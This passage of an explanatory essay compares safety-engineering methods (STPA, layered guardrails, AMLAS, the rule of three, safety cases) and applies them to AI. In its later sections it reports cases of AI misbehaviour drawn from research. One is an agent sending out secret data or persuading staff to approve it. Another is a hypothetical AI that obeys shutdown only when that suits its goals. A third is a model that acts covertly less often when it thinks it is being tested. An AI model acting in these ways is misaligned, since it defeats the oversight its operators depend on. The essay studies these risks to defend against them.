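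Engineers have since adapted HAZOP to software and to the vision systems of self-driving cars. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts it for people who make safety decisions about frontier AI. They spend 90 minutes, without automated help, working through prompts such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to find objections that nobody has recorded. Another exercise tests whether the decision-makers can find a few errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

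### Leveson's accident model and STPA

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said at first that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky, so neither braked. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, agreed that both drivers had made mistakes, but it also criticised the car's design. The car let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a vehicle crossing its path, so the crash could happen without any part of the car breaking.

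Dobbe uses this crash to explain why Leveson rejects chains of events as a model of accidents. People who look for such a chain tend to stop at a technical fault or a careless operator. They overlook wider conditions that could also cause the next accident, such as a design that encourages inattention.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system within constraints. For the Tesla, one constraint might be that Autopilot runs only where it can detect crossing traffic. Each constraint has to be enforced by what Leveson calls a controller, which can be a program, a driver, a manager or a regulator. A controller needs a goal that includes the constraint, a way to act, feedback on what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. The Tesla's driver could brake and look at the road, but if he believed that the car would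 notice a crossing lorry, his model of the car was wrong. Leveson argues that many accidents happen because a controller's model does not match the real process.

STPA turns this idea into a procedure. For the syringe pump, its four steps might go as follows:

1. The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and on the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient receiving more morphine than she can tolerate.
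2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. The pharmacy sets dose limits, the nurse sets the rate and the pump moves the syringe. Arrows in the other direction stand for feedback, such as the pump's display and the patient's breathing.
3. They ask of every control action when it would be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, or too long or short. A nurse who pauses the pump ten minutes after the patient's breathing slows has done the right thing too late.
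4. They look for causes. Perhaps the alarm sounds so often that the ward has turned it down, or one nurse has fourteen patients that night.

An analyst drawing a fault tree could also include the overworked nurse, if he thought of her. STPA makes the analyst more likely to include her, because its second step is to draw a diagram that includes the nurse and the people who set her rota.

### When two safeguards fail together

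The figure of one silent overdose in a million hours holds only if the motor and the alarm fail independently. If both use the same power supply, a surge could speed up the motor and silence the alarm at the same time. Safety engineers look for common-cause failures like this one before they multiply probabilities.

AI developers also put safeguards in layers. The *International AI Safety Report* advises using several independent, overlapping defences. It mentions the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which each defence is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times.

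A smaller example shows how much depends on independence. A company puts two guardrails, programs that block harmful requests, around its chatbot. Each misses 1 harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, the proportion that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each guardrail's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps neither guardrail has learned to recognise harmful requests in Welsh. That cause alone lets 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of harmful requests past both. The other misses, 0.009 for each guardrail, still coincide only by chance. The total is

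0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

Suppose two guardrails each miss 1 in 100 harmful requests, and a tenth of each one's misses are shared because neither handles Welsh. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor. Nearly eleven times as many harmful requests get through both guardrails as the 1 in 10,000 that would if they failed independently. Adding a third guardrail with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three fully independent guardrails would let through 1 in a million. The company would therefore do better to train one of the existing guardrails to handle Welsh than to add a third that can't.

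Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect in safeguards for AI agents, which can delete files or change databases by themselves. Before an agent acts, a separate language model can judge whether the action is safe, and fixed rules can check the text for dangerous patterns. Yang collected 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1 per cent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 per cent. The rules missed 13.4 per cent, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

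Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln *P* / ln *g*

*P* is the rate at which all the layers miss together, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent guardrails score 2. The pair with the Welsh problem scores about 1.5, so it protects about as well as one and a half independent guardrails. Yang's pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and the pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. The rules had an advantage because their developers had adjusted them using some of the same cases.

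Long before chatbots, some programmers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would rarely fail on the same input. John Knight and Leveson tested this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 48 versions of the original program, and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

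Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is worrying for AI that supervises other AI, because people may come to rely on it more as models' mistakes become more alike.

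Similar training data may not be the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 once extreme questions had less influence, but models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Peculiarities of the questions could also produce this pattern, and Yang also could not separate shared weaknesses from difficult cases. Adding a second guardrail trained on different data should help if similar training data is to blame, but it may miss the same harmful requests if they are simply hard to recognise.

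All these figures are also calculated as though harmful requests arrived by chance, but an attacker can search for requests that get past every layer. Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns companies facing one not to rely on a score near 2. The International AI Safety Report also considers layered defence unlikely to be enough on its own, because that approach focuses on preventing accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model more broadly, saying that it assumes random failures and that safety science has moved beyond it. The paper argues that risk depends on the structure of a system, so defences should go where that structure makes them most useful.

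### How rare is rare enough?

Aviation regulators allow failures to be more frequent if they do less damage. Under European and American guidance for certifying large airliners, a failure that seriously adds to the crew's workload should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. One that could kill a few of the people on board should occur less than once in ten million hours, and one that could destroy the aircraft less than once in a billion. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead set a relative limit, deciding that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face.

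McDermid and colleagues mention a typical target of at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, but found that attempts to get round AI models' safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time in published tests. More recent figures vary with the test. In Yang's study, the fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent of dangerous actions overall, but 52.9 per cent in a set of unfamiliar cases, such as changes to cloud accounts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a safeguard on a small, older model let through 3 per cent of harmful requests under one kind of attack and 19 per cent under another. They could not show that any two of their seven safeguards failed differently.

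These percentages can't be compared directly with one in a billion because the units differ. Aviation targets count failures per hour of flight, whereas the AI tests count failures per dangerous request or action. To convert one into the other, suppose that an office agent proposes one dangerous action an hour and that Yang's two judges are the only safeguard. An action will get past them about every 19 hours. To limit serious harm to once in a million hours, at most about one in 52,000 of those missed actions could cause it. That might be realistic for an agent that books meeting rooms, but hardly for one that can change prescriptions.

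It is hard to choose what to count for the worst harms. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework proposed keeping incidents below a set level for some dangerous models. McDermid and colleagues object that any number of incidents above zero seems highly undesirable when the harms are this severe. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act. A company could then tolerate some incidents and learn from them, provided several other safeguards would still have to fail before anyone was harmed.

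Some safety engineers do not want to begin with probabilities. Leveson thinks people may understand risk better in other ways, and Dobbe applies this idea to AI. A single low probability can hide many dangerous situations that nobody has described. He wants designers to expect the model to fail and to check that something else will then keep people safe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, adds that there is little data on severe harms from frontier AI, so expert judgement may be more suitable than calculation. A company releasing a new kind of model lacks the decades of experience that an airline regulator can draw on.

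### Hazards and capability thresholds

AI developers usually organise their safety policies around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. DeepMind's 2024 framework covered models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves, help people develop biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework at the time also covered persuasion.

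McDermid and colleagues do not consider any of these abilities a hazard or a failure mode, because a model that can run copies of itself might use them to look for signs of cancer or to draw cats. In their view, the closest engineering concept is a "particular risk", a single event with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They also compare the ability to speed up AI research to a common cause, since it could help bring about the other three dangers.

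Engineers can restate a hazard as a design rule. If the hazard is that an agent sends confidential files outside the company, the rule is that it must not do so, and engineers can start working out how to prevent it. A capability threshold marks the point at which a company needs more protection, but people still have to work out how the capability could lead to harm.

Mylius thinks developers could use both. STPA can reveal safeguards that depend on a model being unable to do something. For example, a company may rely on an employee to check an agent's work. That is safe only if the agent cannot persuade the employee to approve something dangerous, so the company has a reason to test how persuasive the model is and set a threshold for that ability.

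One advantage of thresholds is that they direct attention to a few very severe dangers. Mylius accepts that if a company already knows which hazards matter most, it should concentrate on those. But he criticizes how companies find them. The frameworks he examined mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method, so it is hard to tell what the experts have missed.

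It is also unclear which hazards they should look for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that some researchers include help with making weapons, while others leave it out to concentrate on misaligned models. The paper also asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself, or only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming. An engineer using Leveson's definition would first ask what the system controls, because a badly specified goal matters more in software that controls a dam's floodgates than in a crossword app.

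McDermid and colleagues propose a way to connect knowledge about models with the hazards of a particular use. AI safety researchers have described general types of failure, such as reward hacking and distributional shift, and engineers could use these as additional HAZOP guidewords, which the York group calls deviation classes. For distributional shift, for example, the designers of a self-driving car would ask whether moving it from France to Germany could lead it to choose a dangerous path. They would then ask whether the two countries use different road signs, and whether the signs they share have the same meaning and size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

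A HAZOP team could use reward hacking similarly. Suppose a housing association has a chatbot that handles repairs, and scores it by the number of cases it closes. The team would ask how the chatbot could raise its score without getting anything repaired. It might close a report of a faulty boiler because the tenant has stopped answering, and the tenant might have stopped answering because of carbon monoxide poisoning. The general failure type has led the team to a specific hazard, and the association can forbid the chatbot to close any case involving gas.

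McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and leave testing it to future research. They also doubt that people could do all the work by hand, because general-purpose models have too many uses and change too quickly. They suggest introducing simulated failures into models, or using AI to search for new deviation classes. Using AI could bring back the problem of shared blind spots if the searching model resembles the model it examines.

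### What happened when researchers tried STPA on AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems. The first was a Dutch model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second was a Canadian program that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin dose. The third was a type of image generator that artists use to plan videos. Rismani met monthly for eight months with two researchers working on the insulin problem, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people.

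An audit of the sepsis model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a doctor trusted the warning too much or misunderstood it. Analysts can find that hazard only if they include the doctor in the analysis. The model's position in the control diagram can also change. Its warning is advice while doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the model becomes a controller and the doctors' decisions become part of what it controls.

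Rismani and colleagues had to adapt STPA. Using ideas from value-sensitive design, they counted loss of privacy, creativity and diversity as harms alongside injury. They also added a cause of harm that STPA seldom considers, a change in a system's abilities after its designers have analysed it. For instance, retraining an image generator may give it abilities that its old filters cannot handle. They also found ordinary organisational problems, such as model developers having no way to report faults to the people who had collected their data.

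These were worked examples rather than a trial, and the paper does not compare STPA with another method on the same system. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against other research and with experts. Her co-authors reviewed the analyses. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest having several different people analyse a system and compare their lists. None of the three systems was an agent that pursues long tasks by itself.

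Mylius did study an agent, though only on paper, starting from a published sketch of a safety case for a language model that carries out research inside an AI company. The company does not know whether it can trust the model, so employees and other software check the model's actions. Mylius lists eighteen hazards and follows one, in which the agent sends secret data outside the company. He then examines four unsafe control actions and a possible cause of each.

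Commercial pressure was one cause. The team might detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because managers want an important project finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The agent might also persuade an employee to approve its work, or a bug might make a software safeguard fail without alerting anyone. A company that tested only the model would probably not discover the problem of commercial pressure, however many questions it asked the model.

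Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. His study shows little more than that this is possible, because the sketch he started from was not meant to be complete. Finding gaps in it does not show that a careful team using another method would have left the same gaps. He accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results, and he suggests a fairer test. A company would give one or two people a single threat to analyse with STPA, compare their findings with those of its usual process, and record the cost.

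Cost is a common objection to STPA, and Mylius answers it with a pilot study at Google. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in Google's services. According to the account of the pilot, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the claim about prevented incidents is a judgment made in hindsight.

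*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) gives analysts a table of ways people could lose control of a system containing AI, to use as prompts in the last step of STPA. The table covers the simplest arrangement, in which a person supervises a process that includes an AI system already in operation. In one entry, an AI system has goals its designers did not intend and obeys a shutdown command only when doing so does not interfere with those goals. Other entries describe everyday problems, such as a supervisor who cannot keep up with the system's speed.

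The paper demonstrates the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online chats. It leaves out groups of AI systems that interact with each other, systems that improve themselves, and supervision by management and regulators. It does not compare the framework with others or claim the framework is the best. It cites Mylius's study as evidence that STPA is useful for AI, so the two papers should not count as wholly independent support.

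### Can the methods cope with a system that deceives people?

Safety engineers usually begin by describing what a system is supposed to do. This is easy for a syringe pump. A chatbot may write a eulogy, check a tax return and explain fractions to a child, so it is hard to list every way it could go wrong. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that looking for deviations works for conventional systems because their narrow purpose lets engineers say what counts as a deviation.

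One reply is to analyse a particular use instead of the whole model. Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague a description of how people used an image generator, so they analysed an artist making and publishing a storyboard. In that process, somebody chooses the prompt, a filter screens the picture and somebody decides whether to publish it. This works for the artist's use, but the company that released the generator still has to deal with everyone else's.

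A more serious objection is that an AI model might work against the engineers who examine it, which the parts of a machine do not normally do. AI safety researchers worry that a capable model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, or mislead the people checking it. Either could distort both the failure rates in a fault tree and the feedback in an STPA diagram.

The loss-of-control paper replies that safety engineers have always dealt with systems that contain people, who can also be deceptive and malicious. A chief executive directs thousands of employees who together know far more than she does, and STPA can describe how she keeps control. Mylius's study gives this reply some support, because he assumed the agent might be hostile and his analysis still produced useful questions about the people supervising it.

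But the comparison with a company has limits. The loss-of-control paper acknowledges that AI may differ from people in how fast it works and how widely it can deceive, and that controlling a superintelligent AI would be a different challenge from running a large organisation. Employees are also constrained by their need for sleep, conflicts with each other and the threat of prison. Analysts can include a deceptive model in an STPA diagram, but they still have to think of what it might do. A model much more capable than they are could do something none of them had considered, and the paper acknowledges that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

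The paper argues that drawing the control structure of a very advanced system could be useful even if nobody could control the system, because the drawing could show designers that they have no effective way to control it and should not build it. This is a sensible use of hazard analysis, though the paper also says that its framework is not meant to decide whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. It leaves open whether the framework could apply to AGI or superintelligence, since there can be no evidence yet.

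## How does assured autonomy justify trust in a system that learns?

Engineers use a hazard analysis to identify what a machine must not do, and then they have to show that it won't do those things. They can check ordinary software against a written specification. For example, if a syringe pump's specification forbids rates above a certain limit, they can find and check the lines of code that enforce that limit.

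Nobody can do this for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, its developers gave it thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusted millions of numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. No line of code defines whether a person half hidden behind a bin counts as a pedestrian. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from such a component and what they manage to write down, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers often prefer to leave requirements implicit in the data, but this works poorly for accidents because they are rare.

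Engineers in assured autonomy therefore restrict where the system may work, check every stage of its development, and test the result.

### Restricting the conditions of use

The operational design domain of a self-driving system can be very narrow. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that avoids hitting pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Its domain is a single-lane country road with clear markings and green fields on both sides. The sun is overhead, the sensors are clean and the car travels at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

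Each restriction removes something the engineers would otherwise have to account for in their argument, such as fog or a second pedestrian. But the restriction helps only if something keeps the car inside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car has to measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark, which assumes that the driver is ready to take over.

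Even within its domain, a system can cause an accident when nothing has broken. The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults and assumes that a car is safe if it works as intended. The international standards body ISO (2022) published ISO 21448 to cover the remaining hazards, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Such hazards may come from an inadequate specification or a component that performs too poorly for the conditions, and the standard mentions machine learning as a particular concern. In the Tesla crash near Williston, where the car had not been designed to recognise a crossing lorry, both the car's design and the driver's inattention would fall under SOTIF.

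In a similarly structured example from ISO 21448, a car steers itself on the motorway while a camera checks that the driver is watching. Under one condition the car's sensors misjudge the road, and under another the camera fails to notice that the driver has stopped paying attention. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver at the same time. Engineers call such conditions "triggering conditions", and much of the work is looking for them.

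Next, according to Borg and colleagues, engineers test the scenarios they already know to be hazardous, then search for unknown ones and add each discovery to the list. At the end they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found, and either accept the remaining risk or change the design. The standard lets them define acceptable risk in several ways, such as deriving a maximum accident rate from traffic statistics or comparing an unwanted tug on the steering wheel with a gust of wind that drivers already cope with.

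The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at his phone, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. This is a significant omission for chatbots, whose users often try to misuse them. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

### Assuring each stage of development

AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components, has six stages and produces 34 items of evidence, including requirements, data sets, test results and written arguments. Together these form a safety case for the component. Borg and colleagues believed theirs was the first full use of AMLAS by people who had not written it.

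In the first stage, engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. SMIRK has one, which is to brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The team identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver may still brake, or it may brake for no reason, which the driver can do almost nothing about. The evidence at this stage is mainly descriptions of the component, the car and the road. AMLAS assumes the system's own safety requirements are correct, so somebody else has to justify them.

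The second stage turns the requirements into measurable targets. SMIRK had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres, and raise false alarms in no more than 0.1 per cent of images. The team took the 93 per cent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it, but this does not show that 93 per cent is safe enough.

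Hawkins and colleagues also warn that some errors matter more than others. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, though both count as one error. At this stage experts review the requirements or try them in simulation. SMIRK's reviewers noticed that it had no requirement to recognise people of every size and appearance. The team added requirements for both size and appearance, but left out people sitting or lying on the road.

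The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant to the domain, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes difficult to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. This gives 16,856 combinations, and the developers may have no picture of, say, a half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They need to find such gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

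Labels can be wrong too. In one study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists first labelled images by majority vote and later by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

SMIRK's developers had perfect labels because the simulator itself placed each pedestrian. They used eight human figures, each walking or running in 616 ways. But the simulator had no figures of girls or female road workers, so the team could not fully balance the data. AMLAS also requires three separate data sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one that the developers never see. If they saw the last set, they might correct the system's errors on those particular pictures without fixing the underlying weakness.

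In the fourth stage, developers train the model, record their choices and run their own tests. SMIRK's false alarm rate was 0.42 per cent in the first results, above the limit of 0.1 per cent, mostly because the network mistook cones and spheres for people. The team had planned for this with a second network, which rejects images unlike those in the training data. Adding it reduced the rate to 0.012 per cent.

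In the fifth stage, people who did not build the model verify it. Engineers from another company tested SMIRK on a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker, none of whom had appeared in the development data. SMIRK met every requirement. But the second network, which had reduced false alarms, also rejected real people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent of images.

In the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved the road worker. He probably looked least like the three figures used in training, who all wore office or casual clothes. Since each figure appeared in about the same number of images, SMIRK must have missed him in more than 8 per cent of the close ones. That is above the 7 per cent limit, but SMIRK passed because the limit applied to all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues did examine children separately, after the results showed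 slightly lower accuracy for them, and found that SMIRK still met the limits.

Engineers can use mathematical proof instead of testing at this stage, but the property they prove may not be the one that matters. For example, they can sometimes prove that a network will give the same answer if every pixel in a picture changes by less than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers learn little from this about how the network will perform in the rain.

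Finally, engineers install the component and test the whole system. SMIRK's testers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked in all 25, including the four with the road worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian was 20 metres away and running towards the car at a moment when it was travelling at 58 km/h, so no detector could have stopped the car in time. The car never braked for a cone or any other object.

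AMLAS also requires the surrounding system to tolerate the component's mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right in only 80 per cent of frames, in a car that decides by majority over several frames. If the errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so common-cause failure is a problem here too, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame may well hide her in the next.

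Borg and colleagues showed that an outside team can complete AMLAS and publish all the evidence, so other people can find problems such as the one with the road worker. Their study did not test whether AMLAS makes a product safer, because no second team built the same brake without it. They stress that nobody should put SMIRK in a real car.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p* with 95 per cent confidence, testers ask which failure rate would produce such a clean run only one time in 20:

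(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a run of n independent trials without a failure rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. SMIRK's testers repeated their 25 pedestrian scenarios with slightly altered speeds and distances, and the car braked every time. Even if these had been 50 independent samples of real driving, they would only have ruled out failure rates above about 6 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million trials, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is a single failure.

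*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A substantial change to the software could also make the miles driven before it irrelevant.

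Driverless taxi companies have since collected much of their evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its mileage and crashes and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

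Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates shows up after fewer miles. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in less than one death over the same distance. The figures are therefore good evidence about injuries but very weak evidence about deaths. Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to get these figures, so they could not have justified the first journey.

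Testers can learn more from each trial if they look for failures instead of waiting for them. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme funded research of this kind. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. A program searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the aircraft stray from the line, and in some of them it left the runway. The researchers worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. But such a search does not produce a failure rate, because the testers choose difficult conditions. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

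### What carries over to general-purpose AI?

Most of these methods depend on knowing where the system will operate. A general-purpose model has no defined setting like the empty country road, because its developer cannot list its uses in advance.

Car engineers already have some experience of this difficulty. ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a part before anyone knows which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. One manufacturer might put a motor on each wheel, while another might put a single motor on the rear axle. The team thought analysing an actual design would have been simpler.

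AMLAS also mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. A picture either contains a pedestrian or it doesn't, so a tester can count the model's mistakes. It is much harder to define a correct eulogy or an acceptable error rate for divorce advice.

Frequent changes are another problem. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update a component. A car maker might do this a few times a year, but a chatbot developer may change the model much more often, and McDermid and colleagues note that users can adapt it further after release. Suppose a clinic spends six months testing an assistant that summarises patients' notes, and the supplier then replaces the model. The clinic has to show that its old results still apply or collect new ones.

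### When a model can recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, and engineers know that they often don't. SMIRK's simulated pedestrians differ from real ones, so a detector may do worse outdoors. A language model might also behave better because it is being tested, which a detector does not do.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 data sets and had models classify each one. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. People scored 0.92. Both scored higher when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task.

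Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that it can. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information from its users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. It acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more often when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's belief that someone was checking. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these 2025 figures may not hold for newer systems.

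A simple calculation shows what this does to the statistics. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* tests provide any evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate becomes

*p* ≈ 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 3 million tests as tests, passing them all rules out only failure rates above one in 100,000, rather than one in a million. If it recognises all of them, passing sets no limit on the failure rate. The tests it doesn't recognise may also be unrepresentative, because tests for the most dramatic dangers, such as the model stealing its own weights, might be the easiest to recognise.

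Volkswagen deliberately built this problem into its diesel cars, programming them to detect laboratory emissions tests and to limit pollution fully only during those tests. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on the road. Engineers can also measure an AI system's behaviour in real use, though honesty is harder to measure than exhaust.

### Separate applications and monitoring

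Because a general model has no defined domain, McDermid and colleagues at York propose one safety argument about the model, covering dangerous abilities and guardrails, and a separate one for each use. A shipping company that adapts a language model to plan voyages could define the waters, ships and weather the system covers, then return to methods like AMLAS. The company can also check each route against charts before a captain follows it, so safety need not depend on the model alone.

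This answer is convincing for voyage planning. But as with the artist's storyboard, the developer still has to deal with everyone who uses the general model directly, including people who want help with a weapon.

McDermid and colleagues also recommend that developers reduce uncertainty before release and then monitor the system for problems they missed. Monitoring has an advantage over testing because it observes real use, which tests may not represent. Hawkins and colleagues describe two ways to start monitoring before anyone relies on the system. A new system can run alongside the old one without controlling anything, or a hospital can spend six months trying a program that diagnoses eye disease while doctors keep the final decision. A company could similarly try an AI agent by recording the payments it would have made while an employee makes the real ones. However, a capable model might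 notice that its payments never go through and behave differently than it would in real use.

Monitoring works best when failures are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to survive. If a chatbot gives wrong train times, passengers will complain and the company can correct it. If it helps someone carry out a biological attack, the developers may not have clear evidence of the failure until it is too late. For failures like this, they need evidence from before release, when a model that can tell it is being tested is hardest to assess.

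## What changed when AI developers borrowed the safety case?

Safety engineers write a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to use, including which test results matter, what they show and what they leave uncertain. A developer needs this explanation even if it has thousands of test results. Since 2024, AI companies and the British government have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI. This is the clearest example of one of these communities taking a tool from another. Some engineers welcome the interest but think AI researchers have left out much of the method.

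### From reactors to hospitals

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. After explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988 and killed 167 people, 1992 regulations required offshore operators to write safety cases. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings now write them too.

Regulators who ask for a safety case usually set a goal and let the operator argue how it will meet that goal. For example, a regulator might ask an oil platform's operator to show that its crew could survive a fire, rather than require every platform to install a certain kind of fire door. The operator might do this by moving the sleeping quarters. This approach suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules.

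British regulators also expect operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator may stop adding protection when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call the remaining danger residual risk. The person or organisation responsible for it, known as the risk owner, has to accept it or pay for more protection.

### How to build one

A safety case has a claim, evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and a context that limits what the claim covers. Suppose a minor injuries unit wants to use software to check X-rays for broken wrists at weekends, when no radiologist is there. The main hazard is that a patient goes home with an unnoticed fracture.

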